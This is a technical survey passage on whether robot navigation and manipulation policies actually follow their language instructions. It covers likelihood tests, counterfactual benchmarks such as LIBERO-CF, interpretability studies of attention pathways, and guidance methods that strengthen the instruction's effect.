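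The two instructions differ only in the part the agent has not yet carried out. The history stays the same, because otherwise the agent might be reacting to what it had seen on the way. The text for the completed steps must still match the path taken, or the agent might lose track of how far it had got. The shared stretch also has to be long enough for both routes to reach the fork facing the same way, or "turn left" could mean a different door.

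Route B's history and beginning provide another context for the same fork, again with both endings. Sun and colleagues kept only the contexts in which at least one of the first four correct actions differs between the two branches. This left 3,252 contexts from 1,648 pairs of routes.

### Scoring the policy's own probabilities

Each context has two instructions and two correct action sequences, one for each branch. Sun and colleagues calculate how probable the policy considers each sequence under each instruction, which gives four numbers. For a sequence of N actions, the score is the average negative log-probability:

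L = −(1/N) × sum over actions k of log p(action k | instruction, history, earlier actions in the sequence)

A lower L means a more probable sequence. For branch A, the likelihood difference is L for A's actions under instruction B, minus L for the same actions under instruction A:

d(A) = L(A's actions, instruction B) − L(A's actions, instruction A)

d(A) is positive if A's actions become more probable when the instruction calls for them. The formula for d(B) is the same with A and B swapped, and *d* is the average of the two. The Both+ score is the percentage of contexts in which d(A) and d(B) are both positive.

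In this made-up example, the figures are average probabilities per action (geometric means, so that their logarithms give −L):

| | Instruction: turn left | Instruction: take the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions for turning left | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Actions for taking the stairs | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The difference is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 for the left turn and ln(0.50 / 0.45) = 0.11 for the stairs. Their average, *d*, is 0.26, so actions are on average about 29% more probable under the instruction that calls for them. Both differences are positive, so the context counts toward Both+.

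Averaging the two differences also removes some unwanted effects. If clumsy wording in the stairs instruction halved every probability in its column, the difference for the left turn would rise by 0.69 and the one for the stairs would fall by the same amount, leaving *d* unchanged. A fixed preference for turning left would not affect *d* either, because it raises the probability of the left-turn actions under both instructions.

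This is a matching task that uses the policy's action probabilities as the matching scores. The actions for turning left and the instruction to take the stairs form a negative pair, so the policy should give those actions a lower probability under that instruction than under the matching one. The agent imagined earlier, whose matching output is perfect but has no effect on its action output, would get a *d* of exactly zero. The policy also can't do well by spotting odd-looking paths, because each comparison uses the same actions under two instructions.

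### Results for four models

Sun and colleagues tested four navigation VLAs. Uni-NaVid and StreamVLN predict several actions at once, while JanusVLN and FutureNav choose one action at a time and see a new image after each. Success is measured on RxR-CE routes in unfamiliar buildings, as reported for the released models.

| Model | Success (%) | Same actions under both instructions (%) | *d* | Gain in probability per action (%) | Both+ (%) |
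|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1 | 85.79 | 0.0127 | 1 | 29.15 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4 | 32.41 | 0.8360 | 131 | 80.38 |
| JanusVLN | 51.4 | 30.75 | 0.3643 | 44 | 72.88 |
| FutureNav | 54.5 | 25.49 | 0.4411 | 55 | 70.60 |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate, but its actions changed in only 14% of contexts when the instruction changed. It samples its actions randomly, so some of those changes may be due to chance. Running the same instruction twice would show how often its actions change without a new instruction.

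Sun and colleagues compare Uni-NaVid's Both+ of 29.15% with a chance level of 25%, which assumes that the two differences are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. That level may be too low. If only two actions are plausible at a fork, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other, so the two differences tend to have the same sign. Random fluctuations could then give a Both+ of up to 50%. Uni-NaVid's score therefore doesn't clearly show even a weak tendency to follow the instruction, but the other three models score well above both levels.

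The success rates also call for caution, because *Uni-NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported 48.7% on the same benchmark, which would rank the model last instead of first. Comparing StreamVLN with FutureNav avoids this problem. Their success rates are almost identical, but StreamVLN's *d* is nearly twice as large. Four models are too few to establish how success and instruction following are related in general, but they show that models with similar success rates can respond very differently to the instruction.

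### Changing course for the wrong reason

JanusVLN and FutureNav changed their actions slightly more often than StreamVLN did, but their probabilities moved only about half as far toward the instructed branch. Sun and colleagues suggest that these models are less confident in their choice of action, so a small shift is enough to change it. The models also get a new image after every action, so one changed action can lead to others.

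Counting changed actions can't distinguish these cases from obedience. A policy that always turned the opposite way from its instruction would change its action every time the instruction switched between left and right, but its *d* would be negative.

NavBind has another comparison that shows how often actions change when they shouldn't. It keeps the ending of the instruction fixed and replaces the history and completed text with those of the other route. The correct actions stay the same, so the agent's actions should too. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they changed:

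| Model | After a new ending | After a new history and beginning |
|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 68 | 49 |
| JanusVLN | 69 | 75 |
| FutureNav | 75 | 72 |

JanusVLN changed its actions more often when it should have kept them than when it should have changed them. Even StreamVLN, which responds best to the instruction, often acted differently at the same fork depending on how it had arrived there.

StreamVLN also responded less when it had already completed more of the instruction. Its *d* was 0.89 when the completed text had at most 47 tokens and 0.77 when it had at least 77. Text length may not be the cause, since a long completed text usually means a long journey. R2R instructions average about 29 words, so the longest group must also consist almost entirely of RxR routes. The type of choice mattered more than length, with a *d* of 1.01 when the instructions called for opposite turns and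 0.74 when the choice was between going forward and turning left.

Sun and colleagues also compared StreamVLN's attention, a measure of how much weight the model gives to each part of the image, under the two instructions. When the two correct action sequences began the same way, the attention maps differed most at the action where the sequences diverged. This would be expected if the new ending shifted the model's attention to the other branch. But the researchers acknowledge that the maps do not establish that the highlighted regions caused the action.

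### Signs of memorised pairings

On routes from the training data, StreamVLN gave the correct actions an average probability of about 63% under the original instructions and 55% under the recombined ones. In unfamiliar buildings, the figures were 56% and 53%.

The joins in the recombined text may be awkward, which could explain some loss in both cases. But they should be about equally awkward in both, and the loss on the logarithmic scale was more than twice as large on training routes. Sun and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the original pairings. Some of the apparent instruction-following on those routes may be the model recognising a beginning and recalling what came next.

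At least 2,367 of the 3,252 contexts (73%) come from the training data. This matters for Uni-NaVid, which trained on both R2R and RxR. The replayed history and the completed text together could identify a route from training, and if Uni-NaVid had memorised that route, it could continue along it regardless of the new ending. That would still be a failure to follow the instruction, but it might be less common in new buildings. Sun and colleagues give separate results for unfamiliar buildings only for StreamVLN, so how Uni-NaVid behaves there is unknown.

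### Whether the test's limits explain Uni-NaVid's result

Sun and colleagues list three limits that might affect the comparison: the test covers only four actions, some joins in the text may be unnatural or ambiguous, and the models move by different amounts with each action.

The four-action window could miss a late response. If Uni-NaVid went forward for a metre under either instruction and only then turned, NavBind would record identical actions. But the window is a reasonable length for Uni-NaVid because it always predicts four actions at once. A model that was going to turn slightly late should usually also give an immediate turn some extra probability, and the average gain was only 1%.

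Awkward joins are a less likely explanation. All four models received the same text, and three of them responded to it. Confusing text would also tend to disrupt a model's actions, but Uni-NaVid's mostly stayed the same.

Step size probably helps Uni-NaVid. It turns 30 degrees per action, so four actions can turn it by up to 120 degrees, compared with 60 degrees at R2R-CE's original setting. Sun and colleagues also kept only forks where the correct sequences differ within four actions at every model's step size. None of the three limits comes close to explaining the gap between 29% and 80%.

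Uni-NaVid does depend on its instructions over a whole episode. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RxR routes in unfamiliar buildings. Masking the instructions at 50% reduced its success by 21%, and masking them at 100% left it navigating almost at random. With ordinary instructions, it succeeded in 59% of episodes in American English and 55% in Indian English, but only 12% in Hindi and 11% in Telugu, which were largely missing from its training. Text that a model can't interpret may disrupt it in other ways, but a policy that ignores language would be unlikely to show drops this large.

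The two results are compatible if Uni-NaVid uses the instruction for something other than choosing a branch. It might use the text mainly to decide where to stop, and choose its route there from its surroundings. NavBind would not detect this, because neither branch ends just after the fork and the test covers only four actions. Uni-NaVid might also depend on the early part of the instruction, which NavBind holds fixed. Running the model to the end of its route under both instructions would help distinguish these explanations. If it uses the text mainly to decide where to stop, it should take the same branch each time but stop in different places.

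## Giving robot arms a new instruction or moving the object

NavBind scores action probabilities, which many robot-arm policies don't provide, so Fang and colleagues looked at which object the gripper went to. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps a LIBERO scene unchanged but gives a counterfactual instruction, which asks for a different task that is feasible in that scene.

### A new task in a familiar scene

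The benchmark has 50 tasks in four suites:

- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) asks for things that were only background in training.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the one the arm learned to pick up in that scene.
- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) puts new targets into tasks with several steps.
- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) asks for objects that do not appear in the LIBERO training data.

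The main measure is the grounding rate, the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the arm completes the task. Fang and colleagues call touching the named object "faithful" behaviour. They also count "biased" behaviour, in which the gripper touches the object from the task the policy learned in that scene. They make the same two counts for completed tasks.

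The table gives averages over the four suites, in per cent, with 50 trials per task. X-VLA is a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the habitual object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

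With their usual instructions, the first three policies succeeded in 94% to 97% of episodes. Given a new instruction, π0.5 completed the old task more than four times as often as the new one. An arm that was only confused by an unfamiliar sentence would be unlikely to carry out a whole task, so this is capable behaviour toward the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent's.

In CF-Long, π0 touched the named object in 20.4% of episodes and the habitual one in 83.1%. The rates add up to more than 100% because the gripper can touch both objects in one episode.

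The averages also hide large differences between scenes. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran three of the suites with π0.5 and got almost the same success rates. The instruction "pick up the cookie box and place it on the plate" appears in several scenes. The gripper closed first on the box in 100% of episodes in one of these scenes and 4% in another.

### Taking away the habitual object

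An arm might also miss the named object because it never learned to grasp that object. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the habitual objects from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the instructions the same. The figures are percentages before and after the removal.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 → 31.9 | 1.1 → 14.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 → 92.7 | 34.4 → 51.1 |
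| π0.5 | 39.3 → 68.5 | 24.4 → 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 → 64.4 | 20.0 → 40.0 |

The arms could reach and move the named objects once the ones they habitually went for were gone, so a lack of physical skill can't explain a good part of the failures. In those episodes, the policy also can't have been repeating one fixed movement regardless of what the camera showed, because the arm would then have closed on the empty spot.

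The control does not show that the arms understood the name. With one object fewer on the table, an arm that reaches for any remaining object will touch the named one more often by chance. Success rates don't show understanding either, because the CF-Spatial tasks, like the training tasks, end with putting something on the plate. Keeping the remaining objects in place and asking for different ones would show whether the arm's choice depends on the words.

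### Two shortcuts behind the same mistake

An arm that touches the named object under a new instruction may only be moving to a location it has learned to associate with the object's name. Suppose a policy has learned to associate "milk" with a certain spot on the table. If the milk is there, the arm will reach it when asked, and LIBERO-CF will count the episode as faithful. If someone moves the milk, the arm will still go to the original spot.

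This is an instruction shortcut, in which the policy uses the instruction to recall a place or movement from training instead of finding where the object is now. A policy with a scene shortcut would instead reach for the scene's usual target. A tester can tell the two shortcuts apart by changing both the instruction and the object's position. In the table, an object's "training place" is where it stood in the demonstrations of picking it up.

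| | Named object in its training place | Named object somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual instruction** | All three go to the named object | Scene shortcut: the old place. Instruction shortcut: the old place. Real following: the named object |
| **New instruction** | Scene shortcut: the scene's usual target. Instruction shortcut: the named object. Real following: the named object | Scene shortcut: the scene's usual target. Instruction shortcut: the named object's training place. Real following: the named object |

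Changing only the instruction (bottom left) does not distinguish the instruction shortcut from real following. Moving only the object (top right) exposes both shortcuts but does not distinguish between them. The three predictions all differ from one another only when both the instruction and the object's position change (bottom right).

Zhang and colleagues tested both cells on the right with two changes from *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The Position change swaps the named object with another one and keeps the instruction. The Task change keeps the scene and changes the instruction to name another object in it. For the Task change, Zhang and colleagues chose five LIBERO-Object scenes in which the newly named object is away from where it stood as the target in training. They did not have to move it, because objects that are targets in one scene appear as background objects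 in a different place in another.

They recorded where the gripper first closed, whether or not the grasp worked. The table gives percentages of the 100 or 200 episodes run for each policy and test. TurboVLA is a small policy built for speed.

| Policy | Position: named object | Position: its training place | New instruction: named object | New instruction: its training place | New instruction: scene's usual target |
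|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 100 | 0 | 15 | 83.5 |
| π0-FAST | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 95.5 | 1.5 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 60.5 | 1 | 78.5 | 18 |

The first five policies looked the same in the Position test but differed when given a new instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA went to the scene's usual target, while π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly named object used to be. π0.5 mostly went there too, though it sometimes found an object that had moved. Across all six policies, the gripper closed first on the newly named object in 2 of 1,000 episodes.

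The 21% for π0.5 may be a little high. In a third of those episodes, the moved object was where the arm had learned to pick up other things, so the arm could have been repeating a movement it had learned. Without them, the figure is 14%.

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA might have followed the scene because they were trained only on LIBERO-Object, where the scene determines the task. That doesn't fully explain OpenVLA-OFT's behavior, since the version that Fang and colleagues tested was trained on all four LIBERO suites and still touched the habitual object in 99.6% of CF-Object episodes.

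These results also affect how to read the "biased" count in LIBERO-CF. LIBERO-Object has only two training places, so the named object and the scene's usual target often have the same one. An arm with the instruction shortcut will then go to the usual target, and LIBERO-CF will count that as biased. This is probably why π0 touched the usual target in 59.4% of CF-Object episodes but never went to it in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The biased count is good evidence that an arm did not follow its instruction, but it does not show which proxy the arm followed.

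A policy may also use different shortcuts in different settings. OpenVLA-OFT does need its instruction in LIBERO-Goal, but its success rate was 0.0% when Zhang and colleagues applied the Position change to that suite. It apparently used the instruction to select a movement that no longer suited the scene.

### What a collapse in success can mean

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with five kinds of change: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording, the task and the surroundings. Success rates fell from above 90% on standard LIBERO to nearly zero when positions or tasks changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of LIBERO-Goal episodes when positions changed, while the other two models scored 0.

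They also describe an arm that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When a can of soup stood in the bottle's place, the arm took the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm grasped at the air. When they changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", it still fetched the salad dressing. Success with a meaningless string, like success with a blank instruction, is only weak evidence that the arm ignores language.

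Zhou and colleagues attribute the high scores on standard LIBERO largely to rote memorisation. Zhang and colleagues' later results fit this explanation better for some policies than for others. The table shows average percentages over three suites. "Reached" means that the gripper first closed on the requested target, or first touched it in tasks without a grasp.

| Policy | Position: reached | Position: succeeded | Task: reached | Task: succeeded |
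|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 38.4 | 9.4 | 21.9 | 9.7 |
| π0 | 37.6 | 7.5 | 33.0 | 24.7 |
| π0.5 | 62.6 | 31.7 | 44.6 | 29.6 |

Some of the failures may come from the tasks themselves rather than from ignoring the instruction. In six of the twenty Position tasks from the Goal and Spatial suites, none of the ten methods that Zhang and colleagues compared ever succeeded. Yet in five of those six, π0.5 reached the right object in 60% to 100% of episodes. The six tasks may require movements that no policy had learned, or may be impossible as set up, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether the arm used its instruction.

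Other tasks are too easy to pass. In Position episodes, OpenVLA-OFT reached the target 85.4% of the time in the Spatial suite and 0.2% of the time in the Object suite. In the Goal suite, it completed changed tasks in 9.4% of episodes. Nearly all the successes came from "turn off the stove", where it scored 92% and which differs by one word from the training task "turn on the stove". If the movement for turning the stove on also satisfies the check for turning it off, a policy could pass without using the new word.

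The distance matters too. Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, cream cheese and wine bottle in LIBERO-Goal to new positions and left their training places empty. These are the shares of episodes in which each policy reached the object, in per cent:

| Policy | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 80.0 | 50.0 | 3 |
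| π0.5 | 100 | 55.0 | 24 |

π0 and π0-FAST usually head for the old place, yet they often reached objects that had moved only a short way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction sends the arm to a familiar area and the camera then corrects the last part of the movement. A small displacement would therefore test that correction, while a displacement of 30 cm or more tests how the arm chooses its destination.

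Doing well on one kind of change doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. APT, a separately trained policy in the same comparison, reached the target more often than π0.5 when the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%) but less often when the object moved (54.9% against 62.6%).

### Different words for the same task

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with 10,030 tasks. It varies the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. Some of the new wordings add irrelevant chatter, and others describe an object through common knowledge instead of naming it.

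Across ten policies, rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven types of change. Moving the camera lowered success far more for some policies. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a new camera position and to 61.0% with new wording.

A policy that ignores its instructions would pass a rewording test, so Fei and colleagues also changed the task, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arms still tended to carry out the original task.

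The evidence supports the claim that the policies did not use the instruction to choose among objects in these scenes. It does not support their broader conclusion that the models tend to ignore language completely. Rewording the instructions would not affect a policy that ignored them, but π0 lost 33 points when its instructions were reworded.

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a total of 84.6% for π0.5, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own method, with 91.2% on reworded instructions. But π0.5 completes only 13.2% of the new tasks in LIBERO-CF, so a model can have a high total on LIBERO-Plus and still rarely follow a new instruction.

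Even its layout tests are a weak test of whether an arm looks for its target, because some of them only add distracting objects, which several policies handle well. OpenVLA-OFT reached the target in 87.7% of layout episodes, compared with 38.4% under LIBERO-PRO's Position change.

Translation changes the wording more drastically. In *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), Dong, Han and colleagues translated the LIBERO instructions into nine languages, including Chinese, French and Arabic, and tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Average success fell from about 97% in English to between 51% and 65%, depending on the language and policy.

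The next table compares their results, averaged over the nine languages, with the scores Fang and colleagues got with no instruction. All values are percentages.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, translated | OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction | π0.5, translated | π0.5, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 57.5 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| Object | 86.9 | 98.2 | 72.5 | 56.6 |
| Goal | 11.0 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 10.2 |
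| Long | 75.6 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 71.6 |

In LIBERO-Goal, the only suite where the scene does not reveal the task, a translated instruction was hardly better than none. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.8% on the Object suite with Spanish instructions, but this is not evidence that it understands Spanish, because the scene reveals the task. In three suites it did worse with translated instructions than with blank ones, so the unfamiliar words still affected its movements even where it did not need an instruction.

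Translation therefore tests whether the arm can handle the wording, not whether it follows the speaker's intent. A policy that ignores instructions can pass in most suites, and one that faithfully follows English will fail in Thai if it doesn't know the language. The failures do show where language matters. Of the 100 that Dong and colleagues examined, 53 first went wrong while the arm was moving to its target and another 18 at the grasp.

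Dong and colleagues also tried to recover the lost performance without retraining. They stored the network's internal states from English training episodes. When the instruction is translated, their method finds the most similar stored states and shifts the current state toward them, but only at steps where the action seems to depend strongly on language. This raised π0.5's average success rate from 55–61% to 80–82%.

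Some of that gain may come from the scene. In three of the suites, the most similar stored states probably come from the same scene and therefore its usual task, so the shift could restore the right behaviour without using the translated words. But this cannot explain all of the gain. Even if those three suites had returned to their English scores, LIBERO-Goal would have needed about 30%, roughly double its uncorrected score, for the average to reach 80%.

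### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

If an arm fails because the instruction affects its actions too weakly, amplifying that effect should help. Fang and colleagues tried this with counterfactual action guidance (CAG). At each point, CAG computes one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

a(CAG) = a(without) + ω × [a(with) − a(without)]

When ω is 1, this is the ordinary policy. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for the π models and X-VLA, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

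Suppose the soup is on the left and the milk is on the right. Without an instruction, the arm would move 3 cm left. If told to fetch the milk, it would still move 0.5 cm left. With ω at 1.5, the result is 3 + 1.5 × (0.5 − 3) = −0.75, so the arm moves 0.75 cm right. If the instruction made no difference to the action, the term in brackets would be zero and no value of ω would change the movement.

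The training-free version gets both actions from the same policy, deleting the instruction for one of them. The other version gets the action without an instruction from a separate model trained without language. The table gives averages over the LIBERO-CF suites, in per cent.

| Policy and guidance | Touched the named object | Touched the habitual object | Completed the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
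| OpenVLA-OFT, none | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, training-free | 5.8 | 81.9 | 0.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate model | 11.3 | 65.4 | 2.1 |
| π0, none | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 |
| π0, training-free | 31.9 | 59.3 | 9.6 |
| π0, separate model | 37.3 | 52.0 | 10.4 |
| π0.5, none | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 |
| π0.5, training-free | 40.5 | 59.8 | 16.8 |
| π0.5, separate model | 46.3 | 52.2 | 21.7 |

The gains for π0.5 support the diagnosis that instructions affect its actions somewhat, but often too little. OpenVLA-OFT hardly improved in the training-free version, even with a much larger ω, as one would expect if the instruction barely affects which object it chooses.

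The separate model gives larger gains but less clear evidence. Two networks can produce different actions for reasons unrelated to language, and CAG amplifies those differences too. Subtracting a model that always reaches for the habitual object may push the arm away from that object without directing it toward the named one. For OpenVLA-OFT, touches of the habitual object fell by 18 points while touches of the named object rose by less than 7.

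Most failures remain even with the better version, as π0.5 still missed the named object in 54% of episodes and left the new task unfinished in 78%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance cannot supply a skill the policy lacks, and they found that setting ω too high makes the movements less accurate. CAG also improved results on a physical arm.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the training-free version lowered π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. When objects had moved, the average rate of reaching them barely changed, from 62.6% to 61.1%, but the rates for individual objects changed a great deal. The rate rose from 28% to 94% for the orange juice and fell from 42% to 10% for the alphabet soup. For the soup, amplifying the instruction had mainly strengthened the model's memory of the old location, and most attempts ended at the butter, which now stood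 there.

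## Whether what the model represents controls what it does

A robot arm may reach for the place where the milk used to be because the network failed to locate the milk in the image, or because it located the milk but didn't use that information to choose the movement. The movement alone doesn't show which happened, so telling the two apart requires looking inside the network.

VLAs such as π0.5 turn their inputs and outputs into lists of vectors called tokens. Image tokens represent patches of the camera picture, instruction tokens represent words, and action tokens represent the coming movement. In each layer, attention determines how much information each token takes from the others. Researchers study these networks in three main ways:

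- **Probing** trains a small classifier to recover a fact, such as which object the instruction names, from the network's vectors. A good probe shows that the information is present.
- **Inspecting attention** shows where tokens take information from, but not whether that information affects the action.
- **Intervening** blocks a connection or replaces some vectors, then checks whether the action changes. Only this method tests cause.

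### What a probe can recover

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They kept the scene fixed and asked for different objects in it, both in LIBERO-Object scenes and on a physical robot. The table shows which object the arm approached or tried to grasp, as a percentage of trials.

| Policy and setting | Requested object | Object from the scene's usual instruction |
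|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| π0.5, physical | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7, physical | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Yet a linear probe identified the requested object almost perfectly in both models.

This test is easy to pass, because the probe used the average of the instruction tokens. The object's name enters the network through those tokens, so a probe should find it there unless the network erases it. The result shows that the network did not erase the name, but not that it had connected the name with anything in the image.

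Before fine-tuning, these vectors in π0.5 clustered by requested object, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. This change fits the arm's behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link.

A tester can check whether a feature causes a behavior or only correlates with it by changing the feature. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) split a policy's vectors into features and named each one after a concept that was nearly always true when the feature was active. They then held individual features at a high value while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 movement concepts, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named way from at most 25% to at least 92%.

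### Where attention goes

Jiang and colleagues also give an example in which they changed the instruction's target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. π0.5's attention from the new target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm grasped it.

Zhang and colleagues measured this attention for more objects and usually found the opposite. They moved nine objects and measured the attention from each object's name to the object in its new position. In π0.5, this averaged 6.4 times the attention to an average patch of the image, but only 1.3 times when the instruction named a different object. In π0, π0-FAST, SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, attention from the correct name was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the image average.

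BBQ sauce was an exception, because π0.5 attended to it less when the instruction named it than when the instruction named some other object. The example from Jiang and colleagues may therefore reflect how π0.5 handles BBQ sauce more than how it handles objects in general.

The difference between the π models arose before anyone fine-tuned them on LIBERO. All three started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, in which name attention follows moved objects. The general-purpose version of π0.5 kept this ability after training on robot data, but the general-purpose versions of π0 and π0-FAST lost it.

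Even so, π0.5's arm usually went to the object's old location. The network might not have used the new location at all, or something else might have outweighed it.

### Cutting the two pathways

In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action tokens by two routes. Image tokens can take in information from the instruction and pass it on, or the action tokens can attend to the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues cut each route by setting the relevant attention to zero in every layer, leaving the image and instruction unchanged.

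If the network does not use the location it has found, cutting the image-mediated pathway should make no difference. If the direct pathway pulls the arm towards the old place, cutting that pathway should help. These predictions were tested by swapping the requested object with another one. The table gives counts out of 200 episodes.

| Pathway cut | Reached the moved object | Went to its training place | Completed the task |
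|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image-mediated | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

After the direct cut, the arm completed more tasks than there were counted reaches, because the count leaves out the two tasks in which the moved object stood at another familiar pickup place.

Both predictions of the internal-conflict explanation held. The image-mediated pathway was already guiding some reaches to the moved object, but the direct pathway often pulled the arm back to the object's old position. A repeat with 250 episodes gave the same pattern, with the number of reaches falling from 35 to 0 or rising to 71.

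In familiar scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes after the direct pathway was cut. Both pathways send the arm to the same place when the object has not moved, so a tester using only these scenes could have concluded that the direct pathway hardly matters.

However, the direct pathway accounts for only part of the shortcut. With both pathways cut, the action tokens had no access to the instruction, yet the arm still went to the object's training place in 86 episodes. In another 74, it went to the only other place where objects had been picked up in training. The image alone must therefore steer the arm towards familiar places.

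Zhang and colleagues also gave the two pathways different instructions. In one orange-juice task, the image tokens received the correct instruction while the action tokens received one for another object. The arm went to where that other object had been in training in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the action tokens received the correct instruction or none. This is stronger evidence than a cut alone because it shows that the direct pathway can send the arm to a particular remembered place. In a second task, with alphabet soup, the substitute instruction only made the arm less likely to return to the soup's old place.

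The results do not hold for π0. After the direct cut, π0 went to the training place in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 before. Cutting the image-mediated pathway reduced this to 126, and in 72 of the other 74 the arm went to the other familiar place. The connections that help π0.5 find an object apparently do not carry the object's current location in π0.

### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

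Zhang and colleagues turned the cuts into a method called pathway-separated guidance (PSG), which needs no further training. π0.5 generates a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps. At each step, PSG calculates the adjustment *v* three times: normally, with the image-mediated pathway cut, and with the direct pathway cut. The differences give the effect of each pathway:

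v(image) = v − v with the image-mediated pathway cut

v(direct) = v − v with the direct pathway cut

PSG then uses this adjustment instead of *v*:

v(PSG) = v + a × v(image) − b × v(direct)

Zhang and colleagues set *a* to 5 and *b* to 1. To calculate the image-mediated effect, they hide only the object names, and only from the main camera's tokens.

Suppose the milk has moved to the right, but the normal adjustment is 2 units to the left, or −2. Cutting the image-mediated pathway changes it to −2.5, so that pathway contributes +0.5. Cutting the direct pathway changes it to −0.5, so that pathway contributes −1.5. PSG gives −2 + 5 × 0.5 + 1.5 = +2, which shifts the movement to the right.

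In the same example, CAG, the method of Fang and colleagues that amplifies the whole instruction, can backfire. If the two effects add up, the whole instruction contributes −1, so amplifying it by a factor of 1.5 changes the adjustment from −2 to −2.5, further towards the old place.

On LIBERO-Object with moved objects, PSG raised the rate of reaching the target from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The tuning of *a* and *b* used some of the test episodes, but the reaching rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on episodes that shared no task or starting state with those used for tuning.

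The gains depended on whether the network had located the object. For milk, reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50, but for BBQ sauce they stayed at 0. When Zhang and colleagues applied PSG to π0, the model reached the moved object in only 6 of 500 episodes. This supports the view that PSG strengthens information the network already has, rather than adding a general tendency to explore.

PSG helped less when the instruction changed and the scene stayed the same. The average reaching rate across three suites rose from 44.6% to 50.4%, so the arm still went to the wrong target about half the time.

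### When masking creates a new problem

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) had already made similar cuts on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, blocking attention between image and instruction tokens, attention from action tokens to the instruction, or both. The table gives π0.5's success rate in per cent, over 200 episodes per entry.

| Attention blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
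| None | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| From actions to instruction | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Between image and instruction | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Both of these | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| From actions to image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

On Goal, the suite where success depends on the instruction, π0.5 still succeeded 96.5% of the time when its action tokens could not attend to the instruction. The instruction must have reached the action tokens another way, most likely through the image tokens. Blocking attention between image and instruction reduced success to 11.5%, about the level of guessing. Shi and colleagues conclude that a visual pathway dominates π0.5's actions and limits the role of language, but these results suggest otherwise, because a pathway from image to action can carry language as well as vision.

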